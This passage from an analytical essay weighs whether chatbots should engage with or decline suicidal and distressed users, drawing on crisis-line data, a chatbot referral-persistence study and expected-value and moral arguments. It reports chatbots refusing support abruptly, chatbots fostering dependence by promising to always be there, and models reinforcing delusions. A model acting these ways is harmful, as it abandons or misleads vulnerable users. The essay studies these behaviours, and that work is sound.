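People who do call a crisis line generally seem less distressed and less suicidal by the end of the call. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a review of 24 studies, most of them about help by phone or text. The exception was a moderated online forum, where 12% of the users surveyed felt worse afterwards. In one American study, 44% of the callers whom counsellors referred to mental health care went on to use it.

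Most of this helpline evidence has the same weakness as before-and-after scores for chatbots, since some callers would have calmed down over the next hour anyway. It would be unfair to demand randomised trials of chatbots while crediting helplines with every improvement during a call. Still, trained crisis line staff can send help to a caller's door, which a chatbot normally can't do.

There is also some evidence about deaths. In July 2022 the United States introduced 988, a three-digit number for its national crisis line. In a research letter, Vishal Patel and colleagues compared later suicides among people aged 15 to 34 with the number that earlier trends predicted (HealthDay, *Launch of 988 Lifeline tied to drop in suicides in teens*, 2026). There were 35,529 deaths by the end of 2024, 11% fewer than the 39,901 expected (AJMC, *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths*,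 2026). Deaths fell by 18.2% in the states where answered calls rose most and by 10.6% in the states with low uptake.

The difference between states suggests that more calls prevented more deaths. But the 10.6% fall where uptake was low suggests that something else also reduced deaths, or that the forecast was too high. The gap of about eight percentage points is probably a better guide to the effect of extra calls than the whole 11%, and even that could overstate it if the states with high uptake were also improving other services. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Launch of 988 hotline linked with drop in suicide deaths among teens* (2026) notes that the researchers can't be certain that 988 was the only cause.

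A crisis line can help only the people who use it. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* cites a 2023 survey in which only 6% of American adults in serious psychological distress said they had used 988 for themselves, though the three-digit number was then about a year old.

A company without its own data might guess that between 1% and 20% of users who get a bare referral would contact a crisis line that night. The low end is a little above what the hotline ad achieved, and the high end is close to the share of people in the Dutch trial who clicked, though clicking is much easier than talking to a stranger. At 5%, 50 of every 1,000 users would call. If counsellors referred all 50 to mental health care and 44% followed this up, 22 would end up in care, though some of them would have got there anyway. Some of the other 950 would call a relative instead, but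 we don't know how many.

### How users experience a refusal

A refusal can also affect people who don't go on to contact anybody. Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals about refusals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, the refusals they read about averaged 4.07 among professionals and 3.64 among users. Both averages are close to the neutral midpoint, and with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. Across both groups, respondents rated the expected long-term effects better (4.07) than the expected short-term ones (3.49).

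The scores may be too low because the researchers took their examples from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences. Only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal themselves while seeking support. The interviews are more useful than the scores, since they suggest why the same reply can help one person and hurt another.

Tang and colleagues divide a refusal into five phases. The user forms expectations of the chatbot, something they write triggers a refusal, the chatbot words the refusal, it usually refers them elsewhere, and they decide what to do next. A problem in one phase can come from an earlier one. One user had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend, partly from newspaper articles, and was furious when it wouldn't discuss something. Another was chatting about how alcohol tired him more as he got older, and the chatbot told him to see a doctor. He said he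 already knew he could do that and felt infantilised.

Referrals caused problems when they pointed users to care they had already found unreachable. Many had turned to a chatbot because they distrusted professional care or couldn't get it. One user avoided 988 because she feared police would turn up and the line had once checked her location. By contrast, a man who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to get help, and wished he had listened sooner.

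Users also responded in different ways. One switched from ChatGPT to Gemini. Another accepted that the chatbot was only being careful, but "still felt like nobody could help me". The professionals mostly supported referring people to human care because they thought a chatbot's replies were too unpredictable in a crisis. One acknowledged that giving users only a crisis number could feel like the chatbot was "hanging up on them".

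The participants wanted chatbots to explain their limits at the start and ask what a user means before treating a message as dangerous. If the chatbot still refuses, they wanted it to attribute the refusal to its own limits so the user doesn't feel at fault, suggest local services the person could realistically use, and check back later. One professional proposed asking which of two crisis lines the user would prefer, since choosing gives people some control. The two buttons in the Dutch trial slightly support offering a choice, but Tang and colleagues didn't test whether any of the advice works.

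In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) propose the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for psychological harm caused by a chatbot suddenly ending an emotional conversation for safety reasons. They compare this to therapy, where ending treatment without warning counts as abandonment. A person who has just confided in a chatbot may feel rejected or ashamed, and may then be less willing to ask anyone else for help.

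This is a plausible hypothesis, but it rests on users' reports, such as a social media post by someone whose supportive conversation suddenly stopped. Ni and Yang present no outcome data and describe their proposal as something for others to test. They suggest that the chatbot acknowledge the person's feelings, explain which rule limits it, and offer a few options, such as a calming exercise or drafting a message to someone they trust. A chatbot that did all this would be engaging within limits rather than declining. So if Ni and Yang are right, their argument is mainly a reason to avoid curt refusals, and it applies less strongly to an early, warm referral.

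### What chatbots do when users turn down a referral

Leading chatbots now rarely just refuse to help when a user discloses suicidal thoughts. *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) describes tests of models from late 2024, in which ChatGPT often wouldn't directly answer low-risk requests, such as one for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, and gave out an old hotline number. Current models almost always name a specific service straight away. Nepal and colleagues wanted to know what happens if the user then declines to use that service.

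In September 2026, researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. In each, the simulated user began by expressing a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, or an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, starting with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." This continued until a reply contained no recommendation or the user had declined ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history, to test whether the chatbot would return to the referral.

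Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. The chatbots differed widely in persistence, which Nepal and colleagues measured as the number of refusals after which a chatbot was still recommending help. Average persistence ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight chatbots, nearly half of those tested, stopped recommending help at the user's first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

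The table shows five of the chatbots. The second column is a share of conversations, and the others are shares of the replies that came after a refusal.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Urged outside help | Asked about barriers to help | Asked about safety | Offered to keep talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.9% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 97.0% | 94.6% |
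| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 43.1% | 0.8% | 98.4% | 100% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 28.5% | 12.2% | 79.9% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 2.6% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Persistently repeating a referral isn't obviously good. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referral almost every time, but it hardly ever asked whether the user was safe or offered to keep talking. Of the five models, it came closest to declining. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety in every reply after the user refused outside help. It almost never mentioned that help again while the user was refusing it, but it returned to the referral in 76% of conversations once the subject had changed.

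Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 173 (2%) asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. The most persistent chatbots dominate this figure because they wrote a large share of those replies. But even if every chatbot counts equally, only about 3% of replies after a refusal asked about barriers. This seems like a fault. If a user is afraid of the police, repeating a phone number nine times won't help, and the chatbot won't learn about the fear unless it asks. The Dutch trial is a reason not to expect too much from asking, although its participants picked a reason from a list and got a prepared answer, which is cruder than a conversation.

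In all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues tested two successive versions, the newer one was less persistent in referring users to help. OpenAI's models changed most, with persistence falling by about half. The researchers can't tell why. They also found that chatbots that dropped the referral sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support, with a rank correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots. By contrast, courses that train ordinary people to help someone suicidal teach them to connect the person with help rather than be the source of it.

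Chatbots were only a little more persistent when the danger seemed greater, going from an average of 3.0 refusals after a passive wish to be dead to 4.3 after a stated intention to act. The difference was larger after the subject had changed. Chatbots then returned to the referral in 40% of conversations that began with a passive wish and 68% of those that began with an intention to act.

These results don't show how many people would have called. The scripted user kept refusing no matter how good the reply was, while real people explain their refusals, soften them or change their minds. With a persistence of 9.94, a frightened person might finally call on the eighth reminder or close the app after the third. The scripted user also had no age or history, and the researchers used the developer interface, without the extra instructions and safeguards that companies may build into their apps.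 Nepal and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear how persistent a chatbot should be.

### Whether safety training gets in the way of therapy

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) claims that safety training leads models to disrupt therapy by reassuring or referring people at the wrong moment. Its main example is prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which the patient describes a traumatic memory in detail and stays with the distress until they learn that they can bear it. A therapist who keeps telling the patient that they are safe, or brings up a crisis line, helps the patient avoid the memory, which is the habit the treatment is meant to break.

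The researchers gave four models 250 moments from synthetic therapy sessions and had three other AI models judge the replies. In one session, a patient is reliving a car crash. A therapist following the protocol would ask how distressed the patient feels and let them continue. One model instead told the patient to notice their feet on the floor and to contact emergency services or a crisis line if they couldn't keep themselves safe. The judges flagged 274 misplaced crisis referrals, and three of the four models produced 272 of them.

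The researchers also gave the models 146 exercises in challenging unhelpful thoughts, plus 29 versions with signs of serious distress added, such as thoughts of self-harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often attached a safety check to the versions with added distress, and GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, left more of them unfinished. The other two models did about as well on these versions as on the original exercises. Those two had done badly in the exposure sessions, which undercuts the paper's claim that the same models fail in both kinds of therapy.

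Many of the replies do look like bad exposure therapy, but the experiment can't show that safety training caused them, because it didn't test the same models without that training. A model might give the same reply because it failed to recognise that the patient was describing the past. The paper's most dramatic result, a collapse in quality when the risk was most acute, comes from only six moments, and its tables are inconsistent about how badly Sonnet 4.6 did in them. No human clinician checked the AI judges, which often disagreed about whether a reply was appropriate. It is also debatable whether asking about safety counts as interference when the patient has just mentioned thoughts of hurting themselves.

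The study is still a useful warning that a polite and accurate referral can be the wrong reply, especially for people who use a chatbot to practise what they are learning in therapy. Joan isn't doing exposure exercises, so the study offers little evidence about whether a referral would harm her.

### The case for declining

Some people would probably be better off if the chatbot declined, and declining early is easier to defend than declining late. If a chatbot tells Joan in its first reply that it can't give emotional support, she has lost a minute and knows what to expect. After a year of nightly conversations, the same reply could feel like losing a friend. Professionals interviewed by Tang and colleagues wanted chatbots to be open about their limits from the start, and one compared this to the list of risks on a medicine label. But a chatbot can explain its limits and still talk to her,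 so honesty alone doesn't require it to decline.

Preventing dependence is a stronger reason to decline. A chatbot that never becomes someone's confidant can't replace a human one. In one of the scripted conversations run by Nepal and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 answered the first refusal of help with "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." That could be comforting at the time, but no company can promise it, as Soulmate's users found out when the app shut down. If someone tells a chatbot that it is the only one they can talk to, and it accepts that role, the statement may become truer with each conversation.

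Declining may also push some people towards care, as it did the man who lived near the crisis centre, although he was angry at the time. Sophie Rottenberg might have confided in someone close to her if ChatGPT had refused to discuss her suicidal thoughts. This is most likely to work for people who have help within reach and are well enough to use it, and least likely for people who have already tried and failed to get care and, if help negation holds here, for those in the worst state.

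A chatbot can refer people to help and keep talking to them, so the case for declining depends partly on whether a refusal leads people to seek help when they would have ignored the same referral in a conversation. It may well do so for some people, since having nobody to talk to at one in the morning is a reason to call someone. A company could test this by randomly assigning users to receive either a refusal with a warm referral or the same referral within a continuing conversation.

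## Weighing engaging against declining in one calculation

A company choosing one policy for users like Joan can combine its estimates of benefit, referral and harm in a single sum. The sum below is in PHQ-9 points per user, and a positive number means fewer symptoms. Several inputs are guesses, so the sum is more useful for finding out which guesses matter than for deciding between engaging and declining.

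### The sum for users like Joan

The pooled trials of generative chatbots found an effect on depression of 0.21 standard deviations. Assume that PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. Then

benefit of engaging = 0.21 × 5 = 1.05 points

This is slightly less than the 1.2 points implied by the wider spread of scores in the trial by Kuta and colleagues.

Declining helps users if it gets them care they would otherwise have missed. Assume that 10% of the users whom the chatbot turns away go on to see a human therapist, that therapy lowers their scores by 3.5 points, and that the other 90% gain nothing. Then

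benefit of declining = 0.10 × 3.5 = 0.35 points

Ten per cent is probably too high. Even if a fifth of these users called a crisis line and 44% of the callers followed up a referral to mental health care, fewer than 9% of the users would get that care.

The sum also assumes the worst about displacement, which is that none of this 10% would reach therapy if the chatbot engaged. In Joan's case, talking to the chatbot would make her give up her place on the waiting list. The general formula is

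lead of engaging = *b* − (*q* − *e*)*t*

where *b* is the benefit of engaging and *t* is the benefit of therapy. The share of users who reach therapy is *q* if the chatbot declines and *e* if it engages. With *e* at zero, engaging leads by 1.05 − 0.35 = 0.70 points per user, before counting any serious harms. If half of the 10% still reached therapy, the lead would be 0.88 points.

This calculation leaves out the possibility that users would call someone they know, such as Joan's sister. If declining also led 15% of users to do so, and each of them gained one point from it (both numbers are invented), engaging's lead over declining would fall from 0.70 to 0.55.

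### Two break-even rates

Declining can win without any harm from the chatbot, if it sends enough people to therapy. Under the worst case for displacement, the two policies are level when

*q* = *b* / *t* = 1.05 / 3.5 = 30%

To include serious harms, we need to decide how many symptom points one of them is worth. Assume it counts as much as 700 points. Engaging then loses its lead when the rate of extra serious harm passes

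0.70 / 700 = 1 per 1,000 users

"Extra" means beyond the serious harm that would happen if the chatbot declined. If refusals push some people into a crisis, those cases are subtracted from the total. If engaging prevents more serious harm than it causes, the extra rate is negative and engaging's advantage over declining grows.

No chatbot trial described here was big enough to check whether the rate of serious harm is below 1 per 1,000. To show that it is, a company would need to follow 3,000 users and find no serious harm, according to the 3/*n* rule that Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. This test is too strict in one way, because some distressed people come to serious harm whatever a chatbot does.

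*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that treating the upper limit from this rule as the actual risk, even out of caution, can lead to bad decisions. The clean record in the trial by Kuta and colleagues gives an upper limit of 2.9%. Using that figure as the risk, at 700 points per case, would subtract 20 points per user and make declining look far better. A trial half the size with the same clean record would make the chatbot look twice as dangerous. The paper recommends using everything already known about the risk and carrying the full range of uncertainty through the calculation.

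### Changing the inputs

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others alone. The last two columns give the rates at which declining draws level.

| Assumption changed | Benefit of engaging | Lead of engaging | Share reaching therapy | Extra serious harms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 0.70 | 30% | 1.0 |
| Effect of ChatGPT against no intervention (0.44) | 2.2 | 1.85 | 63% | 2.6 |
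| Unfavourable end of the stricter interval | −0.2 | −0.55 | Already behind | Already behind |
| Therapy worth 2.2 points, not 3.5 | 1.05 | 0.83 | 48% | 1.2 |
| Half of the 10% reach therapy even if the chatbot engages | 1.05 | 0.88 | 60% | 1.3 |

The result depends most on the benefit of engaging. At the unfavourable end of the stricter interval, the chatbot makes symptoms slightly worse, so declining is better even if nobody comes to serious harm. If we read that interval as a spread of plausible values, the true benefit has about a one in eight chance of being below the 0.35 points credited to declining. The real chance is higher, because the interval does not account for bias and most of the trials were at high risk of it.

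The estimate of 3.5 points for therapy may be too high. *Effects of Mental Health Interventions on Depressive Symptoms, Anxiety, and Sleep Quality* pooled seven trials in university students and found an average benefit of 2.21 PHQ-9 points, with an interval from 0.89 to 3.54. The 3.5 estimate is almost at the top of that interval, although some of the interventions weren't therapy and results from students may not apply to Joan.

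### Which comparator to use

A chatbot's effect depends on the alternative, so each calculation needs its own figure for the benefit of engaging. A health service considering a chatbot for people on its waiting list, such as Joan, can use a trial that compared the chatbot with a waitlist. For somebody who sees no need for treatment and isn't waiting for any, a trial against no intervention is a closer match. For a user who already sees a doctor, the right comparison is usual care. A company deciding between its chatbot and a link to a self-guided course needs a trial that compared the two.

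The choice of comparison group can change the answer a lot. *Standalone smartphone apps for mental health*, an older review, found that apps reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations compared with waitlists, but by only 0.17 compared with other control groups, which was not statistically significant. In this calculation, those effects would be worth 2.05 and 0.85 points. Declining would need to lead 59% of users to therapy to match the first effect, and 24% to match the second.

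The estimates for engaging and declining also need similar comparators. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) starts from considerable evidence that waitlists make therapy look better than it is. If a company took its therapy figure from waitlist trials and its chatbot figure from trials with tougher comparisons, it would accidentally favour declining. A randomised trial of engaging against declining would avoid this problem by measuring the difference in outcomes directly.

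### How medicine does these sums

Doctors have weighed benefits against rare harms for a long time, and *A Review of Quantitative Risk–Benefit Methodologies for Assessing Drug Safety and Efficacy* found 12 formal ways of doing it. The best known is the number needed to treat (NNT), which Laupacis, Sackett and Roberts (1988) introduced in *An Assessment of Clinically Useful Measures of the Consequences of Treatment*. It is the number of patients who must get one treatment instead of another for one extra patient to have a good outcome:

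NNT = 1 / difference in the rate of the good outcome

The number needed to harm (NNH) works the same way for bad outcomes, so one extra serious harm per 1,000 users is an NNH of 1,000.

Chatbot trials mostly report average scores, which don't convert neatly into numbers of people helped. The app review converted an effect size of 0.33 into a number needed to treat (NNT) of 5.43, and the same method gives about 8.5 for the generative chatbots' effect size of 0.21. An effect of 0.21 means that a random chatbot user has a 56% chance of doing better than a random member of the control group and a 44% chance of doing worse. The NNT is one divided by the gap of about 12 percentage points, so it doesn't mean that one user in 8.5 gets well.

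An NNT also has no meaning without its comparator. *Number needed to treat (NNT) in clinical literature* explains that it is a comparison between two options and that it varies with the patients' baseline risk, the time frame and the outcome. A company that advertised "the NNT" of its chatbot would leave out most of what a reader needs to interpret it.

Sinclair, Cook and colleagues (2001), in *When should an effective treatment be used?*, worked out how low the NNT has to be for a treatment to be worth its side effects:

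threshold NNT = 1 / (sum of each harm's rate × its relative value)

The relative value is how bad the harm is compared with the outcome the treatment prevents. Suppose one serious harm counts as much as 100 people doing better. With an NNT of 8.5, engaging stops being worthwhile when extra harms reach 1 / (8.5 × 100), or about 1.2 per 1,000 users. This ignores anyone who would go to therapy if the chatbot declined. The result is close to the earlier answer only because the invented weights are similar.

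All these formulas assume that the doctor knows what the patient has, whereas Joan's message could mean suicidal thoughts or a bad week at work. Pauker and Kassirer dealt with this kind of doubt in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give their formula for the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat:

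threshold probability = 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*)

*B* is the net benefit of treating somebody who has the disease, and *H* is the net harm of treating somebody who doesn't. Here the disease is a high risk of suicide and the treatment is declining. Suppose that engaging causes one extra serious harm per 100 high-risk users and none among the rest. That harm averages 7 points per high-risk user, so declining is better than engaging by 6.3 points for them and worse by 0.70 points for everyone else. The threshold is 1 / (1 + 6.3/0.70) = 10%. If engaging and declining were the only options, the chatbot should decline whenever the user has a more than 10% chance of being at high risk.

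Pauker and Kassirer also considered running a test before deciding, which a chatbot can easily do by asking users about suicidal thoughts. If 5% of users like Joan were at high risk and all of them answered honestly, treating those users differently would gain 0.05 × 6.3 = 0.32 points per user over engaging with everyone in the same way. Real answers are less reliable. A chatbot that declined as soon as someone admitted to suicidal thoughts would also teach people to lie to it, so it would do better to use the answer to change how it engages.

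### Trading symptom points against deaths

The calculation depends heavily on the 700 points. Health economists measure illness and death on one scale using quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). *Incremental decreases in quality-adjusted life years (QALY)* explains that perfect health counts as 1 and death as 0, so a year in a state worth 0.5 is half a QALY. *Mapping functions for the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 to generate EQ-5D-3L* (Mukuria, Franklin and Hinde, 2024) provides formulas, based on data from four trials, for estimating a person's place on a similar scale from their depression and anxiety scores.

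Here is a rough example with invented numbers. Suppose that one PHQ-9 point is worth 0.02 on the scale, that the benefit of engaging lasts three months, and that someone Joan's age who dies loses 40 years worth 0.8 each.

- One point for three months is worth 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005 QALYs.
- A death costs 40 × 0.8 = 32 QALYs, or 6,400 points.
- Engaging loses its lead at 0.70 / 6,400, which is one extra death per 9,100 users or so.

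On the same numbers, 700 points is 3.5 QALYs. That might be about right for a long psychotic episode, but it is far too little for a death. The answer also depends on how long the benefit lasts. If it lasted a year, a death would count as 1,600 points and the break-even rate would be one in 2,300.

One extra death per 9,100 users is 11 per 100,000. If users like Joan died by suicide at the world rate, about 2 in 100,000 would do so in three months, and engaging would have to make suicide almost six times as common to lose its advantage over declining. Her own risk is probably higher, since she is depressed. In a group where 500 in 100,000 die by suicide each year, a rise of 9% would be enough. A chatbot trial would have to enroll hundreds of thousands of people to detect a rise that small, so the calculation can make engaging look safe for the average user and still be nearly worthless for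 the users we worry about most.

Many people would reject the exchange rate itself. It equates one death with 6,400 people feeling slightly less depressed for three months, and their one-point improvement is well below the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues consider clinically important. Someone could reasonably hold that improvements too small to matter to anybody don't add up to a life. But an average improvement of one point may come from a minority who improve by five points, which is enough to matter to them.

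Medicine has no agreed source for the weights either. Djulbegovic and colleagues' formula includes a term for how much a particular decision-maker minds the harm relative to the benefit. Holden (2003), in *Benefit-Risk Analysis*, proposed taking the weights from patients by asking what they would risk for a given improvement. A company could ask its users, but the same person may answer differently when feeling well than when in distress late at night.

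Very large weights can also produce nonsensical results. IMI PROTECT's *RV-NNH (Relative Value adjusted Number Needed to Harm)* describes an NNH that includes such weights and cautions that it can be so close to zero that it is hard to interpret. With one death per 1,000 users and a weight of 6,400, the adjusted NNH would be 0.16 people.

I think it is sensible to report symptoms and deaths separately and then state the trade the policy implies. For a million users like Joan, engaging would bring 700,000 points of relief and could raise or lower the number of deaths by an unknown amount. A company could set the highest risk of death it will accept and choose the most helpful policy within that limit. Choosing weights cannot settle the moral question of whether sums like these are the right test at all.

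### Averages that hide people who get worse

An average benefit of 1.05 points could mean that every user improves by about a point, or that 80% improve by 2.5 points while 20% get worse by 4.75 (0.8 × 2.5 − 0.2 × 4.75 = 1.05). Most people would judge a chatbot with the first result very differently from one with the second.

A trial can't identify which individuals the chatbot made worse, but it can compare how many people got worse in each group. *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents* made this comparison across 38 trials. Symptoms got reliably worse in 6% of young people who had therapy and 13% of those in control groups, so the average improvement didn't come with more people getting worse. Chatbot trials should report the same two percentages, broken down by how heavily people used the chatbot and how ill they were at the start, because a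 company can write different rules for groups it can recognise.

### How the inputs change with severity

If a user wishes they were dead but has no plan, the effect on their symptoms might be much like the effect on Joan's. But their baseline risk of suicide is higher, so a given percentage change in that risk matters more, whether it rises or falls. In the high-risk group above, a reply that cut suicides by 9% would double engaging's advantage over declining, and one that raised them by 9% would eliminate it.

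Medical formulas often assume that a treatment prevents a fixed proportion of bad outcomes and causes harm at a constant rate. Djulbegovic and colleagues divide the rate of harm by the proportion prevented to get the baseline risk above which treatment is worthwhile. If engaging prevented 10% of suicides but caused one death per 100,000 users, it would save lives on balance wherever the baseline risk was above 1 in 10,000. The people at highest risk would then benefit most from engagement. But the rate of harm from a chatbot probably isn't constant, because a reply that seems to agree with a suicidal thought is dangerous mainly to people who already have such thoughts.

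Once someone says they intend to act, reaching a person may be worth far more than 3.5 points. Suppose that 1 in 100 people in this state would die without help, and that reaching a crisis counsellor halves the risk. At 6,400 points per death, each person who gets through gains 32 points, and the break-even rate for successful referral falls from 30% to about 3%. This strengthens the case for referral but not necessarily for declining, because the formula depends on *q* − *e*, the number of people who reach help *because* the chatbot declined. If a chatbot that keeps talking gets as many people to call, declining gains nothing.

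For users with psychosis or mania, the benefit of engaging is unknown. Trials have mostly excluded these people, so there is no basis for applying the 1.05-point figure to them. If the true benefit is zero, only harm and referral matter in the calculation. In Transluce's simulated conversations, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania between 2% and 36% of the time. Nobody knows how many such replies lead to serious harm, but if one in 100 did, models would cause between 0.2 and 3.6 serious harms per 1,000 conversations. The top of that range is well above the break-even rate in Joan's case. Declining might not achieve much either, since people who don't believe they are ill have little reason to follow a referral.

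Eating disorders need a different outcome measure, because a person's mood could improve while their eating gets worse. The Therabot trial provides a little evidence of benefit. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, reports that symptoms of eating disorder risk also fell more among Therabot's users than on the waitlist, though being at risk isn't the same as having the disorder. A general-purpose chatbot may also do harm in conversations that nobody classes as emotional, such as a request for a diet plan, so a harm rate measured only in conversations about distress would be too low.

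Nearly every input changes for minors. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pooled 21 studies of adolescents and young adults and found an overall effect of 0.35 standard deviations on distress. If that carried over to the PHQ-9, the benefit of engaging would be 1.75 points instead of 1.05. But therapy seems to work well for young people too. In the review of children and adolescents, 54% of those in therapy reliably improved, compared with 32% of those in control groups, although the advantage in response rates had disappeared after 13 to 24 months. A minor who dies also loses more years of life. A 14-year-old usually has an adult nearby who could act, but may need that adult's help to get any care, so the number of young users who tell a parent could matter more than the number who call a helpline.

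The average benefit can also be tiny because most users aren't ill. For example, Rosie, the chatbot for mothers, beat a book club by only 0.23 points. If we replace 1.05 with 0.23, declining does as much good as engaging when only 7% of users reach therapy. That figure would be wrong for mothers who are depressed. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, notes that about one in eight women have depressive symptoms around the time of pregnancy and birth.

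### Which measurement would change the decision most

Value of information analysis is a way of deciding what to research. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces versions of the idea to Schlaifer in 1959, Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1967. Fenwick, Steuten and Knies (2020), in *Value of information analysis for research decisions*, introduce it for health care, where a decision made under uncertainty can turn out wrong and harm people's health. The value of information is how much we expect it to improve the decision, so it has no value if no possible result would change the decision.

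Suppose a company thinks there is an 80% chance that engaging causes 0.2 extra serious harms per 1,000 users and a 20% chance that it causes 3. The average is 0.76. At 700 points per harm, that subtracts 0.53 points per user and leaves engaging 0.17 points ahead of declining, so the company engages. If it knew that the true rate was 3, it would decline and avoid a loss of 1.40 points per user. There is a 20% chance of that, so knowing the rate is worth 0.2 × 1.40 = 0.28 points per user. For a million users, that is equivalent to preventing 400 serious harms.

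The same method gives a value for the other inputs. In each row, the company learns one quantity exactly and keeps its average guess for the rest.

| Quantity | What the company believes beforehand | Value of knowing it, in points per user |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of extra serious harm | 80% chance of 0.2 per 1,000, 20% chance of 3 | 0.28 |
| Benefit of engaging | Bell curve around 1.05, as wide as the stricter interval implies | 0.16 |
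| Share of declined users who reach therapy | 2% or 18%, equally likely | 0.06 |

If we ignore serious harm, the break-even rate is 30%, so engaging is better than declining whether 2% or 18% of people would reach therapy. Including serious harm lowers the break-even rate to about 15%, which makes declining better if the share is 18% but not if it is 2%.

The ranking depends on the company's initial beliefs. If it had good reason to think the harm rate was below 1 per 1,000, measuring the rate more exactly wouldn't change its decision, and it should spend the money on a better trial of the benefit. Hardly anyone can currently have good reason to think so. *A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support* found that only 18% of studies had safety protocols for detecting risk and 16% for harmful content, and Yesil describes minimal safety reporting in the 20 pooled trials.

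The most useful missing number is therefore the difference in serious harm between engaging and declining among high-risk users.

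## Moral objections to using no care as the baseline

In the sums above, engaging came out 0.70 PHQ-9 points ahead of declining for each user like Joan, before counting serious harms. People who defend chatbots often draw a moral conclusion from results like this: a company does nothing wrong by offering a mediocre chatbot to people who would otherwise have no help. Here is the "better than nothing" argument in full:

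1. If the chatbot declined, many distressed users would get no professional help.
2. Engaging leaves these users better off than declining would.
3. Whatever leaves people better off than they would otherwise have been does not harm them.
4. It is not wrong to offer people something that does not harm them and that they freely accept.
5. So it is not wrong for a company to have its chatbot engage with these users.

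Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims. Premise 1 is true of many users because of the treatment gap, and premise 2 is probably true on average. But premise 3 is about individuals, so a good average isn't enough to support it, because the chatbot still harms any user it makes worse. Most of the moral objections are to premises 3 and 4.

### Whether harm depends on what would have happened otherwise

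Premise 3 comes from the counterfactual account of harm, on which an act harms someone if, and only if, they would have been better off without it:

harm = well-being without the act − well-being with it

The counterfactual account has trouble with pre-emption, where one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can stop taking a medicine overnight. It wrongly says yes, and he ends up in hospital. If it had declined to answer, he would have asked a second chatbot, received the same bad advice and ended up in hospital anyway. The account therefore implies that the first chatbot didn't harm him, which is hard to believe. It would also let any company excuse its bad advice by pointing to a competitor's. The man's case is plausible, since many of Ash's users moved to another chatbot when it closed.

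One fix is to say that an act harms people when it causes them to be in a bad state, whatever would have happened otherwise. Another is to judge the two companies together and say they jointly harmed the man, because he would have been fine if both chatbots had answered well. The second fix does not settle how much blame each company deserves.

The counterfactual account also counts every failure to help as a harm. If engaging with Joan would have left her 1.5 points better off, then declining harms her by 1.5 points, and so does any stranger who could have cheered her up by the same amount but didn't. A company that uses this account to defend engaging therefore can't also claim that declining is harmless.

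The main alternative is a moralized account, which measures harm from what other people owe the person. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) uses a baseline of this kind in its definition of harmful exploitation, which must leave people with less than they had before and also less than they had a right to. The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict. Suppose Joan scores 12.5 a month after the chatbot engages with her:

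| Baseline | Joan's score at that baseline | With the chatbot, she is |
|---|---|---|
| What she would otherwise have had | 14 | 1.5 points better off |
| How she was when she wrote | 13 | 0.5 points better off |
| What she would have with the therapy she is entitled to | 9 | 3.5 points worse off |

The 3.5-point shortfall is a fair complaint, but it matters who owes Joan the therapy. If a landlord illegally cuts off a tenant's heating and a neighbour lends her a coat, the neighbour hasn't harmed her just because a coat is less warm than a radiator, but the landlord can't use the coat as a defence. Similarly, an AI company that never owed Joan therapy can reasonably compare its chatbot with no care, but a health service that owes her therapy can't make the same comparison when it sends her a link to a chatbot instead.

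The company does have some duties to her, such as not giving her dangerous advice. The same duty applies to the man in hospital. He was entitled to accurate advice or none, so the first chatbot left him worse off than he was entitled to be, whatever advice its competitor would have given.

A moralized account can't settle the argument by itself, because we must already know what people owe each other to apply it. The encyclopedia describes a similar dispute about exploitation. Hillel Steiner thinks exploitation depends on an earlier injustice, while Robert Goodin thinks we must protect vulnerable people whatever made them vulnerable. On Goodin's view, the company has duties to Joan even though it had nothing to do with the waiting list.

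### Causing harm and allowing it

Many people think it is worse to push someone into a river than to fail to throw them a rope, even if the person drowns either way. A calculation that compares engaging with declining leaves out this difference, because it subtracts the deaths a chatbot prevents from the deaths it causes.

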